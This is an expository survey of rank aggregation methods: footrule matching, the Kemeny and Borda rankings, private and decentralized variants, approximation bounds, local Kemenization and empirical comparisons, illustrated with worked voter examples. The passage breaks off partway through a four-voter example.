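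For the eleven voters, the first cut separates the top two places from third. Items b and c each appear in the top two on eight ballots and a on only six, so a goes last. Five ballots rank b first and none rank c first, so b goes first and c second. The result, b>c>a, is the exact footrule ranking.

An early cut can be a mistake that later cuts do not correct. Suppose two of the five b>c>a voters switch to c>b>a. The counts for the top two positions stay the same, so the procedure again returns b>c>a, which now has a total of 28, although a>b>c has a total of only 26. Alimi and colleagues therefore also pick one input ranking at random and return whichever of the two rankings has the lower total. This guarantees an expected total of at most twice the minimum. In their experiments on simulated and real rankings, the totals were close to the minimum.

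### Weights and restrictions that fit the table

Matching also works with any measure of disagreement in which an item's contribution depends only on that item and its position. A user can therefore give some voters more weight, or count errors more heavily when they misplace a favourite rather than an outsider, or when they occur near the top. *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings* (2012) designs its weights to keep this property. It contrasts them with the position weights of Ravi Kumar and Sergei Vassilvitskii, for which matching no longer works.

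*How to aggregate Top-lists* (2018) uses a one-sided cost that counts only the places by which the consensus puts an item below its position on a ballot. On complete rankings, the places lost equal the places gained, so this cost is exactly half the footrule distance and gives the same consensus. For b>c>a, the whole cost of 12 comes from the six voters who put a first, because a drops two places from its position on each of their ballots. The one-sided cost is useful mainly for lists that name only their top items, for which Dwork and colleagues use a different, scaled version of the table.

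Restrictions on single items are easy to add. For example, a program can keep an item in the top ten by removing its edges to all lower positions. Restrictions on groups are harder, and *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) proves that adding fairness requirements for groups of items makes the matching problem NP-hard. Someone who wants each group to have a fair share of the top places therefore cannot expect an exact answer just from extending the matching.

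### Keeping ballots private

A consensus ranking can reveal something about the voters, especially when there are few of them. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. In its strictest form, replacing one ballot may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2025) gave the first method for footrule rankings that meets this standard. The method adds noise to the table of distances between items and positions, then finds the matching with the smallest total as usual.

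A voter's position for one item affects all n costs in that item's row, so hiding the voter's influence by adding noise to each cost directly would take enough noise to make the table unreliable. Hillebrand and colleagues instead record, for each item, how many voters place it in certain blocks of positions, and how far into each block those positions lie. With eight positions, the blocks are the two halves, the four quarters and the eight single positions. A voter who puts an item sixth contributes only to the blocks 5–8, 5–6 and 6.

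The program can reconstruct every cost from these noisy totals. For third place, it combines the blocks 1–2, 4 and 5–8, which together contain every position except the third. For block 5–8, it adds the distances from position 5, plus 2 for each voter in the block. Each voter affects about log n blocks per item instead of n costs, so the program needs to add much less noise.

The matching uses n cells of the table, so errors in the costs raise the result's total by at most about 2n times the largest error. With the strict definition, the average footrule distance per voter exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

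n³ log n / (εN).

Earlier lower bounds by Daniel Alabi and colleagues show that no private method can do much better. Two rankings are at most n²/2 apart, so the guarantee is useful only if the number of voters is well above n log n / ε. The method suits a survey with many thousands of respondents and a few dozen items, but is of little use for combining rankings from four search engines.

In a second version, voters add noise to their data before sending it, so they don't have to trust whoever collects the ballots. Its excess is of order n^2.5 √(log n) / (ε√N), which falls more slowly than the first version's as voters are added. Ignoring constants, the number of voters must be well above n log n / ε², which at ε = 0.1 is ten times as many as the first version needs. Voters send their data only once, whereas the earlier private method for Kemeny rankings by Alabi and colleagues needed several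 rounds of communication.

### Computing without a central machine

In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation*, van Elst, Le Caillec and colleagues (2026) consider a network in which no single computer holds all the ballots and voters can exchange messages only with their neighbours. To compute the Borda count, the method repeatedly picks two neighbours at random and replaces both voters' positions for each item with the average of the two. Each exchange leaves the overall sum unchanged, so every voter's numbers gradually approach the true average positions.

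Repeated averaging does not produce the medians that their footrule method needs, so the method estimates them with a more complicated procedure. Each voter then sorts the items by estimated median. This is the shortcut described above, so even perfect estimates would give a total of 26 for the eleven voters instead of 24. In simulations with 151 voters and eight items, the estimates of the medians took slightly longer to settle than those of the averages, but the mean squared error of both fell below 0.5 within 1,000 exchanges.

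Exact matching would also be possible in such a network. Each W(i, p), divided by the number of voters, is an average over voters, so the ordinary averaging procedure could give every voter the whole table. Each voter could then run the Hungarian algorithm separately. With eight items, this means exchanging 64 numbers instead of eight, which is a modest amount of extra communication for an exact result. With thousands of items, the size of the table would be the main obstacle.

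A very long ranking may also not fit in one machine's memory. *A Scalable and Unified Framework to Weighted Rank Aggregation* (Carmel, Das and Nguyen, ICALP 2026) gives the example of a scholarly search engine that ranks more than 200 million papers. Many machines can share the work, but no known algorithm computes the matching in a fixed number of rounds of communication when each machine's memory is much smaller than one ranking.

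Carmel and colleagues therefore avoid the matching. Their method repeatedly draws three input rankings at random, takes the median of each item's three positions and sorts the items by these medians to produce a candidate. It also draws some single input rankings as candidates. It then estimates each candidate's total distance from the input rankings, using a small sample of them, and returns the candidate with the lowest estimate. With high probability, that candidate's total distance is at most 1.75 times the minimum, plus a margin that shrinks as the samples grow.

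The figure of 1.75 comes from balancing two cases. If a reasonable share of the ballots have an average distance from all the ballots of at most 1.75 times the minimum, the random draws will almost certainly include one of them. Otherwise the ballots must be so far apart that going from one to another through the best ranking adds little distance. For three random ballots, this added distance, summed over all three pairs, is on average at most about 0.75 times the minimum average distance. Carmel and colleagues prove that the sorted medians are no further than this sum from the best ranking. By the triangle inequality, their average distance from the ballots is then at most 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 times the minimum.

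If three of the eleven voters' ballots are drawn at random, they give b>c>a whenever at least two of them are b>c>a. This happens in 70 of the 165 possible draws.

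## How far apart the three results can be

For any two complete rankings, the footrule distance is at least the Kendall tau distance and at most twice as large. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved this in 1977. With K for the Kendall tau distance and F for the footrule distance, their inequality is

K ≤ F ≤ 2K.

A footrule ranking never has more than twice as many pairwise disagreements with the input rankings as a Kemeny ranking, and a Borda ranking never has more than five times as many.

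### Proving the inequality

The upper bound holds because K swaps of neighbouring items are enough to turn one ranking into the other. Each swap moves two items by one place each, so it changes the footrule distance by at most 2, and K swaps change it by at most 2K.

For the lower half, we turn the first ranking into the second by exchanging pairs of items that may be far apart. An item's target is its position in the second ranking. Let x be the lowest item that still has to move down, in position p with target t. No item below x has to move down, so the items in positions p + 1 to t all have targets at t or above. Their targets can't all lie between p + 1 and t, because one of them would then be t, which is x's target. So at least one of these items, y, in position q, has its target at p or above. We then exchange x and y.

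Both items move q − p places towards their targets without overshooting, so the footrule distance falls by exactly 2(q − p). The exchange reverses the order of x and y, and of each of them with the q − p − 1 items between them. These are 2(q − p) − 1 pairs, so the Kendall tau distance falls by at most that number. Repeating such exchanges brings every item to its target, where both distances are zero. The footrule distance falls by more than the Kendall tau distance at every step, so it was larger to begin with.

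Reversing a list of ten items takes five of these exchanges, between pairs that are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 places apart. Together they reduce the footrule distance by 50 and the Kendall tau distance by 45.

Some pairs of rankings reach the upper limit. Swapping two neighbours gives K = 1 and F = 2, and moving the top item of ten to the bottom gives K = 9 and F = 18. Exchanging the top and bottom items of ten gives K = 17 and F = 18, which is close to the lower limit. With n items, this exchange gives K = 2n − 3 and F = 2n − 2, so F/K approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it.

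*Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) extends the inequality to items of unequal importance. An item of weight 3 counts as three items that always move together. If a, b and c have weights 1, 2 and 3, the Kendall distance between a>b>c and b>c>a is 5 and the footrule distance is 10, again a factor of two. The paper's most general version also weights positions and accounts for similarity between items, and it keeps the two distances within a factor of three of each other.

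### Why a footrule ranking costs at most twice the minimum

The inequality holds for each ballot, so it also holds for totals over all ballots. Let f be a footrule ranking and k a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues used the inequality to get the factor of 2, and *How to aggregate Top-lists* writes out the steps:

Kemeny cost of f ≤ footrule total of f ≤ footrule total of k ≤ 2 × Kemeny cost of k.

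The first and last steps are the two halves of the inequality. The middle step holds because f has the lowest footrule total of any ranking. For the eleven voters, f is b>c>a and k is a>b>c. The four numbers are then 15, 24, 26 and 26.

The same reasoning works in the other direction, so a Kemeny ranking has at most twice the lowest footrule total. Half the lowest footrule total is also a lower bound on the Kemeny score, which gives a quick check on a particular result. For the three ballots of Condorcet's paradox, every ranking has a footrule total of 8, so no Kemeny score can be below 4. The minimum is exactly 4, whereas adding up the smaller count for each pair of candidates gives a bound of only 3.

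A larger version of Condorcet's paradox shows why the factor of 2 can't be improved. It has n ballots of n items, and each ballot after the first is the previous one with its top item moved to the bottom. Every item occupies every position exactly once, so all the rows of the footrule cost table are the same, and every ranking has the same total footrule distance, (n³ − n)/3.

The Kemeny costs of these rankings are far from equal. After j moves, a ballot disagrees with the first one on j(n − j) pairs. Adding these up gives the first ballot a Kemeny cost of (n³ − n)/6. This is half the footrule total, so it is the minimum. The reversal of the first ballot costs n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/6, which is larger by a factor of

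(2n − 1)/(n + 1).

This is 1.25 with three items, 1.73 with ten and 1.97 with a hundred. A matching program might return any of the tied rankings, including this reversal.

The example also works without a tie. If one more voter submits the reversal, the reversal becomes the only footrule ranking. Its Kemeny score is then at least (2n − 1)/(n + 4) times the minimum, which is 1.91 for a hundred items and still approaches 2 as n grows. The Borda count does equally badly because it also produces the reversal. All the items have the same average position until the extra ballot puts them in reverse order.

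### The factor of 5 for the Borda count

The footrule argument doesn't apply to the Borda count, because squared displacement can be many times larger than the other two distances. Exchanging the top and bottom items of ten gives a footrule distance of 18 but a squared displacement of 162. With n items, the ratio of squared displacement to footrule distance can be as high as n − 1, so no fixed factor works for every n.

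Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, found a way round this by comparing rankings with the list of average positions. Let C be the average Kendall tau distance from a Kemeny ranking to a ballot. For ballots, the proof has four steps:

1. Add up, over all items, the gap between an item's position in the Kemeny ranking and its average position. An item's gap to its average position is at most its average gap to its positions on the ballots. The sum is therefore at most the average footrule distance from the Kemeny ranking to a ballot, which is at most 2C.
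2. The Borda ranking sorts the items by average position, and no ranking is closer to a list of numbers than the one that sorts them. Its sum of gaps is therefore also at most 2C.
3. By the triangle inequality, the footrule distance between the Borda and Kemeny rankings is at most 4C. Their Kendall tau distance can't be larger than that.
4. Going from a ballot to the Borda ranking by way of the Kemeny ranking therefore takes at most C + 4C = 5C on average.

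Most of these steps use loose bounds. For the eleven voters, the Kemeny ranking has a Kemeny score of 13, so the proof allows a Borda ranking to score up to 65, but the actual score is 14. The two rankings differ only by a swap of a and b. Even with this exact distance, the last step allows for all eleven voters to disagree with the swap. Six disagree and five agree, so the score rises by only 1.

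The proof also shows that the Borda ranking lies within a footrule distance of 4C of the Kemeny ranking, and the triangle inequality gives the same limit for a footrule ranking. If the voters nearly agree, C is small and all three results must be close together.

### Can ballots come near 5?

Coppersmith and colleagues showed that 5 is the best possible factor for a more general problem, which is to rank the players in a round-robin tournament with as few upsets as possible. Ranking players by number of wins corresponds to the Borda count.

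Their bad tournaments consist of many blocks of 2x + 1 players. Within a block, earlier players beat later ones, and earlier blocks mostly beat later blocks. The exceptions are upsets by players in the second half of each block against some players in the first half of the previous block. The last player in the block wins x of these games, the second-last wins x − 1, and so on, which leaves all the players in a block with about the same number of wins. A much smaller set of upsets, against players two blocks earlier, then roughly reverses the order of each block when players are ranked by wins.

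The best ranking has about x²/2 upsets per block. Ranking by wins has those upsets plus about 2x² more, from nearly all the games within the block, so it has about five times as many in total.

No set of complete ballots can produce such a tournament. Its all-or-nothing results would require the voters to agree unanimously on every pair, and unanimous voters can't produce a cycle. More generally, anyone who ranks x above z must rank x above y or y above z, so the share of voters who prefer x to z can't exceed the share who prefer x to y plus the share who prefer y to z. *Rank Aggregation* (Freund and Williamson, 2015) includes this condition in its description of the problem.

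Ballots can still do considerable damage. Take 100 pairs of items, a₁ and b₁ up to a₁₀₀ and b₁₀₀:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 99 | a₁>b₁>a₂>b₂>…>a₁₀₀>b₁₀₀ |
| 1 | b₁>b₂>…>b₁₀₀>a₁>a₂>…>a₁₀₀ |

The Kemeny rule returns the ranking shared by the 99 voters. Its cost is 5,050, all from the one dissenter. The dissenter puts every b 100 places above its partner, while each of the others puts it one place below. So b₁ beats a₁ by one Borda point, and the same happens in every other pair. The Borda ranking is therefore b₁>a₁>b₂>a₂>…, which contradicts the 99 voters on 100 pairs. Its cost is 14,850, or 2.94 times the minimum, and adding more pairs brings the ratio closer to 3.

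Longer groups push it further. Suppose the majority ballot lists a great many groups of s items. A dissenting ballot moves the item in place c of each group up by tc groups, for some large number t, and puts the later members of a group first where items land together. With st majority ballots to one dissenting ballot, the Borda count reverses every group except near the ends of the list. Each group then adds st disagreements for each of its s(s − 1)/2 pairs. The dissenting ballot contributes about t(s + 1)/3 for each of those pairs, with or without the reversals. The ratio is therefore about

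1 + 3s/(s + 1),

which is 3 for pairs and approaches 4 as the groups get longer.

The best factor for complete ballots is therefore at least 4 and at most 5. Some rules have a better factor on ballots than on tournaments. For ranking items by the number of majorities they win, Phung and Hamel give a factor of 4 on ballots and 9 on tournaments, but for the Borda count they give only the tournament factor of 5.

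### Rules with no fixed factor

Some familiar voting rules have no such limit. *An Algorithmic View of Voting* (Fagin, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) classifies rules by whether they always come within some constant factor of the best ranking. Ranking by average position, median position or number of majority wins does so under Kendall tau distance, the footrule and Spearman's rho. Plurality voting, the single transferable vote, and the minimax rule of Simpson and Kramer do not when naturally extended to whole rankings.

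If 99 voters rank a>b>c and one ranks c>a>b, the Kemeny ranking is a>b>c, with a total of 2 pairwise disagreements.

- Plurality voting sorts by first places. Item a has 99, c has one and b has none, so the result is a>c>b.
- The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places. It removes b before c, which again gives a>c>b.
- The minimax rule looks at the largest number of voters who prefer any one rival to an item, and ranks the item with the smallest such number first. The number is 1 for a, 99 for c and 100 for b, so the result is a>c>b once more.

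That ranking contradicts 99 voters on the order of b and c and the remaining voter on the order of a and c. Its 100 disagreements are fifty times the minimum, and the ratio grows with the number of voters. The Borda count and footrule matching both return a>b>c.

A constant factor of any size means that when voters are nearly unanimous, the result is close to what they agree on, which these three rules don't ensure.

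### The eleven voters under all three measures

Here are the three consensus rankings of the eleven voters, with percentages for how far each total lies above the lowest in its column:

| Method | Ranking | Kemeny cost | Footrule total | Squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | a>b>c | **13** | 26 (+8.3%) | 36 (+5.9%) |
| Borda | b>a>c | 14 (+7.7%) | 28 (+16.7%) | **34** |
| Footrule | b>c>a | 15 (+15.4%) | **24** | 42 (+23.5%) |

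Each method does best, by definition, on the measure it minimises. In the Kemeny column, Borda is 7.7% above the minimum and the footrule is 15.4% above it. Their approximation factors, 5 for Borda and 2 for the footrule, might suggest the opposite order.

There is no contradiction, because a factor is an upper limit over all possible profiles. It doesn't predict a typical result, and a method with a lower limit can still do worse on a given profile. Here both limits are too high to matter. Even the worst ranking, c>b>a, has a total distance of 20, which is 54% above the minimum, so every ranking is within a factor of 2.

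The factors matter more when the best ranking contradicts only a small share of the comparisons, because a bad ranking can then contradict many times as many. Even then, the gap depends on how the ballots disagree. In the example with 100 pairs, the Borda ranking contradicts almost three times as many comparisons as the Kemeny ranking because one dissenter moves items a long way. Footrule matching finds the Kemeny ranking because more than half of the ballots are identical, so every item's median position is its position on those ballots. With the rotated ballots and the extra reversal, both methods return the same poor ranking.

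How often real voters produce such patterns is an empirical question, and no worst-case proof can answer it.

### Repairing a ranking with local Kemenization

A cheap procedure often removes part of the excess cost. Dwork and colleagues call it local Kemenization. It starts from any ranking and builds a new list as follows:

1. Take the items one at a time, from the top of the starting ranking to the bottom.
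2. Add each item at the bottom of the new list.
3. While a majority prefers that item to the one directly above it, swap the two.
4. When no majority supports the next swap, leave the item there and take the next one.

In *Rank aggregation basics*, MacIver describes this as insertion sort that uses majority votes as comparisons. It may need about n² comparisons, but the number of swaps equals the Kendall tau distance between the starting ranking and the result, so a good starting ranking makes it fast.

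The Kemeny score can't rise, because each swap of neighbours lowers it by the margin of the majority that supports the swap. Two items that have swapped never swap back, so the total reduction is the sum of the margins for all the pairs whose order has changed.

The procedure starts from the Borda ranking b>a>c and puts b in the list first. It then adds a below b, and a moves up because it beats b by 6 votes to 5. Finally, it adds c, which stays at the bottom because it loses to b by 3 votes to 8. The result is a>b>c, which lowers the total number of pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings from 14 to 13.

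The footrule ranking b>c>a needs two swaps. Item c stays below b, but a moves above c, which it beats by 6 to 5, and then above b, which it beats by the same score. Each swap removes one pairwise disagreement with the input rankings, reducing the total from 15 to 13, and the result is again a>b>c.

These voters have no majority cycle and no tied pair, so every starting ranking would lead to the same final ranking. In that ranking, each item beats the one directly below it. Without cycles, each item must then beat everything below it, and only the Kemeny ranking has that property.

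Even if there are cycles, no item in the finished list is directly below an item it beats. The earlier proof of the extended Condorcet criterion needs only this property, so the list always satisfies the criterion and puts any Condorcet winner first. Dwork and colleagues wanted this as a defence against spam. If fewer than half of the search engines rank a spam page above the good pages, it loses its comparisons with them and ends up below them.

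Lowering the Kemeny total can raise the other measures. Dwork and colleagues found that the footrule distance never rose in their experiments, but they didn't know whether this was always true. It isn't, because for the eleven voters, going from b>c>a to a>b>c raises the footrule total from 24 to 26. Going from b>a>c to a>b>c also raises the squared displacement, from 34 to 36.

### Where local Kemenization stops short

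When majorities form a cycle, swaps of neighbours can get stuck before they reach a Kemeny ranking, as in the earlier four-item example. Freund and Williamson analyse a three-item profile with one voter in the first camp and equal numbers in two others. With five voters in each of the larger camps, it looks like this:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a>b>c |
| 5 | b>c>a |
| 5 | c>a>b |

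Item a beats b by 6 to 5, b beats c by 6 to 5, and c beats a by 10 to 1. Starting from the single voter's ballot, a>b>c, the procedure makes no swap, because both pairs of neighbours are already in majority order. But this ranking puts a above c against the preference of ten voters, and it has 20 pairwise disagreements with the ballots. The Kemeny rankings, b>c>a and c>a>b, have only 12 each. Putting c above a would mean moving c past b first, which voters oppose by 6 to 5.

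Whether this happens depends on the starting ranking. The Borda ranking of the same voters is c>b>a, with a Kemeny score of 13. Starting there, the procedure moves b above c and ends at b>c>a, which is a Kemeny ranking.

With three items in a majority cycle, Freund and Williamson show that no ranking's total Kemeny distance from the ballots can be more than twice another's. This limit doesn't hold with more items. Suppose a group A of ten items replaces a, a group C of ten replaces c, and each large camp has ten voters instead of five. Every ballot orders the items within each group the same way. The single ballot A>b>C still has every adjacent pair in majority order, because b separates the two groups. Its total distance is 2,200, while b>C>A has the minimum, 310. Larger groups and camps can increase this ratio without limit.

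Local Kemenization therefore does not guarantee a constant approximation factor by itself. But it never raises the Kemeny score, so it preserves the factor of the ranking it starts from, which is 2 for a footrule ranking and 5 for a Borda ranking.

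## Measured differences on complete rankings

On real and simulated profiles, the Borda ranking's Kemeny score is usually far below its worst-case bound of five times the minimum. In the largest comparison described here, it was at most 2.5% above the minimum. There is much less evidence on footrule matching. Researchers have compared it with the other two methods by Kemeny score, but no published comparison seems to report totals for all three objectives on the same real profiles.

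### Where the rankings come from

Many experiments draw on the PrefLib library, which Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh started in 2013. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, counted 701 elections from 36 sources in it. Most of these record people's opinions about candidates, films or food, and tend to have either few items or many ties and gaps. Only 165 had ten or more items and not too many ties.

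In the library's best-known survey, Toshihiro Kamishima asked 5,000 people to rank the same ten kinds of sushi, which gives a complete profile with n = 10 and N = 5,000. Search results are at the other extreme, with four input rankings and hundreds of items.

Boehmer and Schaar collected another 7,582 elections, mainly from sport, music charts, and rankings of cities, countries and universities. Some typical sizes are:

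| Source | One input ranking is | Profiles | Average n | Average N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 seasons | a race | 42 | 22 | 13 |
| Spotify charts, by day | a country's chart | 375 | 21 | 49 |
| Men's tennis, by year | a week's world ranking | 29 | 62 | 50 |
| Tour de France | a stage | 95 | 83 | 20 |
| College football, by week | a media outlet's ranking | 415 | 98 | 77 |
| Universities, by year | a criterion | 4 | 123 | 19 |

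To get complete rankings, Boehmer and Schaar deleted items and input rankings until every remaining ranking covered every remaining item. The table includes only profiles that still had at least 15 items. Every remaining comparison comes from the original rankings, but the deletions can be large. The average Formula 1 season shrank from 44 drivers to 22, and the average university profile from 833 institutions to 123, leaving the regular competitors and the best-known universities.

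For their experiments, they drew smaller profiles of 15 items and 30 rankings from each source. Most of these had a Condorcet winner, and different voting rules often chose the same winner. This is a sign of real agreement, because completely random votes on 15 items produce a Condorcet winner less than half the time. But it is weak evidence about the order of the other 14 items, which a consensus ranking also has to get right.

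### The comparisons of 2009 and 2011

Two studies set the methods against each other on a large scale. Schalekamp and van Zuylen (2009), in *Rank Aggregation: Together We're Strong*, sent 37 queries to four search engines and merged the results with many different algorithms. They also chained algorithms together, so that one started from another's output. Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, repeated the 37 queries and added other data. They ran 104 algorithms and combinations on 49 profiles:

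| Data | Profiles | n | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web queries | 37 | 275 to 348 | 4 |
| Women's giant slalom, 2008–09 | 1 | 59 | 16 |
| Mallows model | 8 | 10 or 50 | 100 or 5,000 |
| Plackett–Luce model | 2 | 10 or 50 | 100 |
| Random rankings | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The Plackett–Luce model gives each item a weight and fills a ranking from the top, choosing each next item with probability proportional to its weight. Ali and Meila included it so that the results would not depend on the Mallows model, which has a built-in link to the Kemeny cost.

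They recorded every algorithm's Kemeny score and running time, and used an integer program to find the lowest possible score for each profile. They then looked for algorithms that no other algorithm beat on both score and time.

Only two areas of this trade-off between speed and Kemeny score were attractive, and the Borda count was at the fast end. In Ali and Meila's experiments, its score was at most 2.5% above the lowest, in line with the results from 2009. On the Plackett–Luce profile with 50 items, it was 0.3% above the lowest. On a nearly random Mallows profile of the same size, every algorithm with a lower score took more than ten times as long as Borda.

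Local search was among the most accurate methods. This version moves each item in turn to the position that lowers the Kemeny cost most, until no move helps. On the web queries, it came within 0.05% of the minimum on average and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the integer program. It beat a branch-and-bound search with limited memory by only about 0.06% on the web queries, but by 1% to 1.6% on the ski races.

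About half of the local searches on web queries reached the exact minimum. Ali and Meila therefore suggest running the search several times from different starting points, and estimate only a 1 in 32 chance that five runs would all miss it. That estimate assumes the runs succeed or fail independently, which their own results make doubtful. The outcome depended much more on the query than on the starting point, so if one run misses the minimum for a query, others probably will too.

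Between the two ends, they recommend only Copeland's method, which ranks items by the number of majorities they win. Its rankings always had a lower Kemeny cost than the Borda count's. On the web queries it took about ten times as long, mostly because it needs a table of pairwise counts. Phung and Hamel later tested approximate methods and also found that Copeland's method tended to give lower Kemeny costs than a relative of the Borda count.

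In the conclusion of their 2011 paper, Ali and Meila mention possible improvements of up to 10–12% from slower algorithms, but they don't name the starting point. If it is the Borda ranking, this figure contradicts the 2.5% limit. The larger figure may come from the web queries, where they expected the most improvement and described Borda's rankings as significantly worse. It would be safer to treat 2.5% as typical of their data than as a limit.

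Ali and Meila solved footrule matching with the Hungarian algorithm and call it one of the slowest methods they tried. On a nearly random profile of 10 items and 100 voters, it was one of 22 algorithms that did not reach the lowest Kemeny cost. The Borda count did not reach it either, but Copeland's method did. The paper gives no excess cost for the footrule and leaves the full results to a supplement, so readers cannot tell from the main text whether the footrule or Borda came closer.

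Speed is no longer a strong objection to the footrule. For 315 items, n³ is about 31 million, which is little work for a modern computer. The footrule's disadvantage in 2011 was that other methods reached a lower Kemeny score in less time. That is a fair objection if the user wants a fast substitute for the Kemeny ranking, but not if they want small differences in position for their own sake.

### Filler in the web and ski rankings

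The web profiles were originally incomplete. Each search engine returned 100 pages. Ali and Meila completed each list by adding the pages that only other engines had returned to the bottom in random order, as Schalekamp and van Zuylen had done. The completed lists had 315 pages on average, so a typical input ranking has 100 real positions followed by 215 random ones. About 47% of its pairwise comparisons are between two pages the engine did not return.

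The engines also overlapped very little. Their four lists of 100 have 400 places but contain 315 different pages, so at most 85 pages can appear in more than one list, and at least 230 appear in only one.

Suppose only the first engine returned page x and only the second returned page y. The first ranks x above y, the second ranks y above x, and the other two engines order them by chance. Half of the time the pair ends in a 2–2 tie, and the other half chance produces a 3–1 majority.

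The Borda count has the same problem. A page returned by only one engine has one real position, between 1 and 100, and three random ones. The sum of the random positions has a standard deviation of about 107 places, while the real positions of two such pages differ by at most 99, so a page ranked first by one engine can easily finish below a page ranked last by another.

A lower Kemeny cost on these profiles therefore partly reflects a better fit to the random filler. It is reasonable evidence of how well an algorithm minimises the cost, which is what Ali and Meila wanted to test, but poor evidence that the resulting list would be more useful to someone searching the web.

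The ski data contain 16 rankings, one for each of the two runs in eight races. Not every skier entered every race, and some were disqualified after the first run. Ali and Meila put the missing skiers last and broke ties alphabetically by surname, so whenever two skiers are both missing, the ranking favours the one whose surname comes first. This creates agreement between rankings that the races did not produce, whereas random filler weakens agreement.

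Other researchers have treated missing pages differently. Betzler and colleagues kept only the pages that all the rankings shared, while PrefLib's *Web Search* data include a version in which the missing pages tie for last place. The larger PrefLib files have around 2,000 pages each, so this choice affects most of the data.

### Strong, weak and no consensus

Ali and Meila explain their results by how much the input rankings agree, and they distinguish three situations.

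When consensus is strong, the rankings cluster around a single order and many algorithms find the Kemeny ranking. Ali and Meila recommend the Borda count in this case because slower algorithms are not worth the extra time.

When voters have no consensus, their rankings are close to random or split into opposing camps. If two equal camps have opposite rankings, all possible rankings tie, and one more ballot can change the result completely. Ali and Meila suggest a fast, simple rule if a decision is still needed. If the aim is to describe the voters' opinions, they recommend reporting that no single ranking does so and looking for groups of voters who agree with each other.

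Weak consensus lies in between, with a common order that is faint or appears only in some positions, usually near the top. The skier rankings, for example, agreed on the best skiers but not on the rest. When consensus is weak, a better algorithm can noticeably lower the Kemeny cost.

A Borda ranking's excess cost over a Kemeny ranking of the same profile comes only from the margins of the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. The excess is therefore large only if many pairs differ and their margins are sizeable. When voters agree strongly, few pairs differ. When votes are random and numerous, many pairs may differ, but the margins are small compared with the number of votes.

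For random votes, simple probability explains the size of the effect. With 100 random ballots, the average pair splits about 54 to 46. A ranking chosen at random contradicts 50 voters per pair on average, and no ranking can contradict fewer than about 46, so the random choice is at most about 9% above the minimum. Ali and Meila's data fit this estimate. In their nearly random Mallows profile with 50 items, the ranking that generated the votes had about 6% more pairwise disagreements with them than the best ranking found.

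With four random ballots, there is much more room for one method to beat another. The smaller of a pair's two vote counts averages 1.25, while a ranking chosen without looking at the ballots contradicts an average of 2 votes per pair, which is 60% more. Cycles prevent any ranking from reaching the 1.25 average, but the potential gap is still much larger than with many ballots. The number of input rankings therefore matters as well as their agreement. A method that does well on a survey of thousands may do noticeably worse when it merges results from four search engines.

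Ali and Meila offer a quick test for whether a slower algorithm is worth running, which divides the Kemeny cost of the Borda ranking by the sum of the smaller pairwise counts. No ranking can have a Kemeny cost below that sum, so a ratio of 1.02 means the Borda ranking is at most 2% above the minimum. All of their simulated profiles had a ratio below 1.02, whether the votes agreed strongly or not at all. The ski races and the web queries formed separate groups, and the expected gains from a slower algorithm were largest on the web queries.

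For the eleven voters, the Borda ranking has a ratio of 14/13, or 1.08, which is a reason to look for a better ranking, and one exists. A high ratio does not always mean that improvement is possible, however. In Condorcet's paradox, breaking the Borda count's three-way tie in favour of one of the input rankings gives a ratio of 4/3, or 1.33, but no ranking is better.

The same test works for a footrule ranking, using its Kemeny score instead of Borda's. For the eleven voters, the footrule ranking has a ratio of 15/13, or about 1.15. Anyone who already has the pairwise counts can check both rankings with almost no extra computation.

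The evidence for the middle situation is limited because every profile in which the choice of algorithm made much difference was a web query or came from the ski races. Those are the profiles with filler, and the web queries also have only four rankings each. The argument from margins explains why weak consensus should matter, but it is uncertain how often weak consensus occurs in complete, unmodified data.

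### Distance from the Kemeny ranking

Boehmer and colleagues measured the Kendall tau distance between the Borda and Kemeny rankings, rather than the Borda ranking's total distance from the voters' rankings. They simulated 10,000 profiles at each of eleven noise levels, with 10 items and 100 voters per profile, and divided each distance by the maximum of 45 pairs.

The noise scale runs from 0, where all votes are identical, to 1, where they are completely random. At 0.5, a vote disagrees with the central ranking of the Mallows model on an average of a quarter of the pairs. The distance between the Borda and Kemeny rankings rose steadily with the noise, from 0 to about 0.1. Even on random votes, the two rankings ordered only four or five of the 45 pairs differently.

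Ranking the items by first-place votes did much worse, especially when the voters nearly agreed. Most items then receive no first-place votes, so a random tie-break determines most of the ranking. The Borda count avoids this because it uses every position.

Repeatedly removing an item and recalculating Borda scores did not bring the ranking closer to the Kemeny ranking overall, but it changed where the two agreed. The Kemeny ranking often matched Baldwin's elimination rule near the top. Near the bottom, it often matched the reverse procedure, which removes the highest-scoring item each time and places it next in the ranking. More voters or more items made the Borda-based rankings more alike. Further simulations with Euclidean models instead of the Mallows model gave similar results.

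With 100 random ballots, a Borda ranking at a distance of 10% from the Kemeny ranking would have less than 2% more disagreements with the ballots. The average margin is about 8 votes, so reversing 4.5 pairs with typical margins would add about 36 disagreements. Any ranking has at least about 2,070, the sum of the smaller counts of all 45 pairs. The increase is probably lower still, because the Borda and Kemeny rankings are most likely to differ on the closest pairs.

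Reversing a pair changes the cost by at most N, so the distance must be at least the excess cost divided by N, as Ali and Meila point out. A ranking close to a Kemeny ranking therefore has a small excess cost. But a ranking far from a given Kemeny ranking can also have no excess cost, because it may be another Kemeny ranking.

Ali and Meila avoided measuring distances for this reason, since many of their web queries had several Kemeny rankings. A small invented profile, which Phung and Hamel use to illustrate their method for settling pairs, makes the difficulty concrete. Like the web queries, it has four input rankings:

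| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c>g>a>d>b>e>h>f |
| 2 | b>e>h>a>c>d>g>f |
| 3 | c>f>h>g>d>a>b>e |
| 4 | e>b>h>c>a>g>d>f |

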